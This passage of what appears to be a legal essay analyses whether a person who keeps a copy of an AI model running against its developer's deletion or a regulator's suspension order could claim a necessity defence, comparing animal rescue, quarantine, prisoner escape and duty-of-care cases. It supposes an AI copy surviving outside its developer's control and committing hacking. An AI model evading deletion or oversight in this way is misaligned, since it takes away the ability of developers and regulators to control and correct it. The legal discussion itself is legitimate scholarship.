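If the copy is a thing, the necessity defence fails for the same reason it did for the woman with the cats. The developer may lawfully delete its own model, so she prevents nothing the law regards as an evil. The defence could still apply if she acted to protect people who depend on the copy. If a clinic were using it to monitor patients when the order arrived, a court might excuse her for keeping it on until the clinic had a replacement.

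Her defense is slightly stronger if the law protects the copy. Suppose that a law requires developers to archive their retired models, that her server holds the last copy of one, and that the developer has found the server and is about to wipe it. By passing that law, the legislature has decided that this deletion is an evil. She would still have to show that she had no time to call the archive or a judge. She would also have to explain why the copy needed to keep running, since she could save the model by copying its weights to a disk and switching the server off.

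A legislature could write a specific rule for such rescues. California lets people break into a hot car to save an animal if they contact the authorities first, then wait with the animal and hand it over. A similar rule would excuse someone who rescued a model and reported it, but not someone who kept it running in secret.

If the copy were a natural person, someone who rescued it would have much less to fear from the developer. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery, so the developer could hardly claim to own the copy, and a charge of misusing a trade secret would be difficult to bring if the secret were part of a person. Trying to erase the copy would be trying to kill a person, so the rescuer could move it to another machine for the same reason that she could hide a neighbour from a gunman.

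But the copy could now commit crimes. She could conspire with it, and she could be its accomplice if she wanted its hacking to succeed. If federal officers had a warrant for its arrest, she could be guilty of harbouring a fugitive even if she regretted what it had done.

Legal personhood for an AI system would also not help someone who hides a copy of it in defiance of a suspension order. The copy would still exist, someone would speak for it at a hearing, and a court could order its release, so the helper would be like someone who hides a patient from quarantine. She would have a better argument if officials planned to delete the copy without a hearing, but a judge would still expect her to go to court as soon as she could. In 1974 a California court allowed a prisoner to plead necessity for escaping an imminent sexual assault, provided that the escaper reports to the authorities after reaching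 safety. A helper who followed that rule would hide the copy only until she could deliver it, switched off, to a court.

At present she can end her involvement by cancelling the account and letting the provider erase the disk. If the copy were a person, that might be the most serious crime she could commit. People generally have no duty to rescue strangers, but someone who takes in a helpless person may have to keep caring for them. In *R v Stone and Dobinson* (1977), an English court upheld the manslaughter convictions of a couple who had taken in the man's sick sister and let her die of neglect. On the same reasoning, the woman could stop paying for the server only after she had saved the copy's state or found someone else to look after it.
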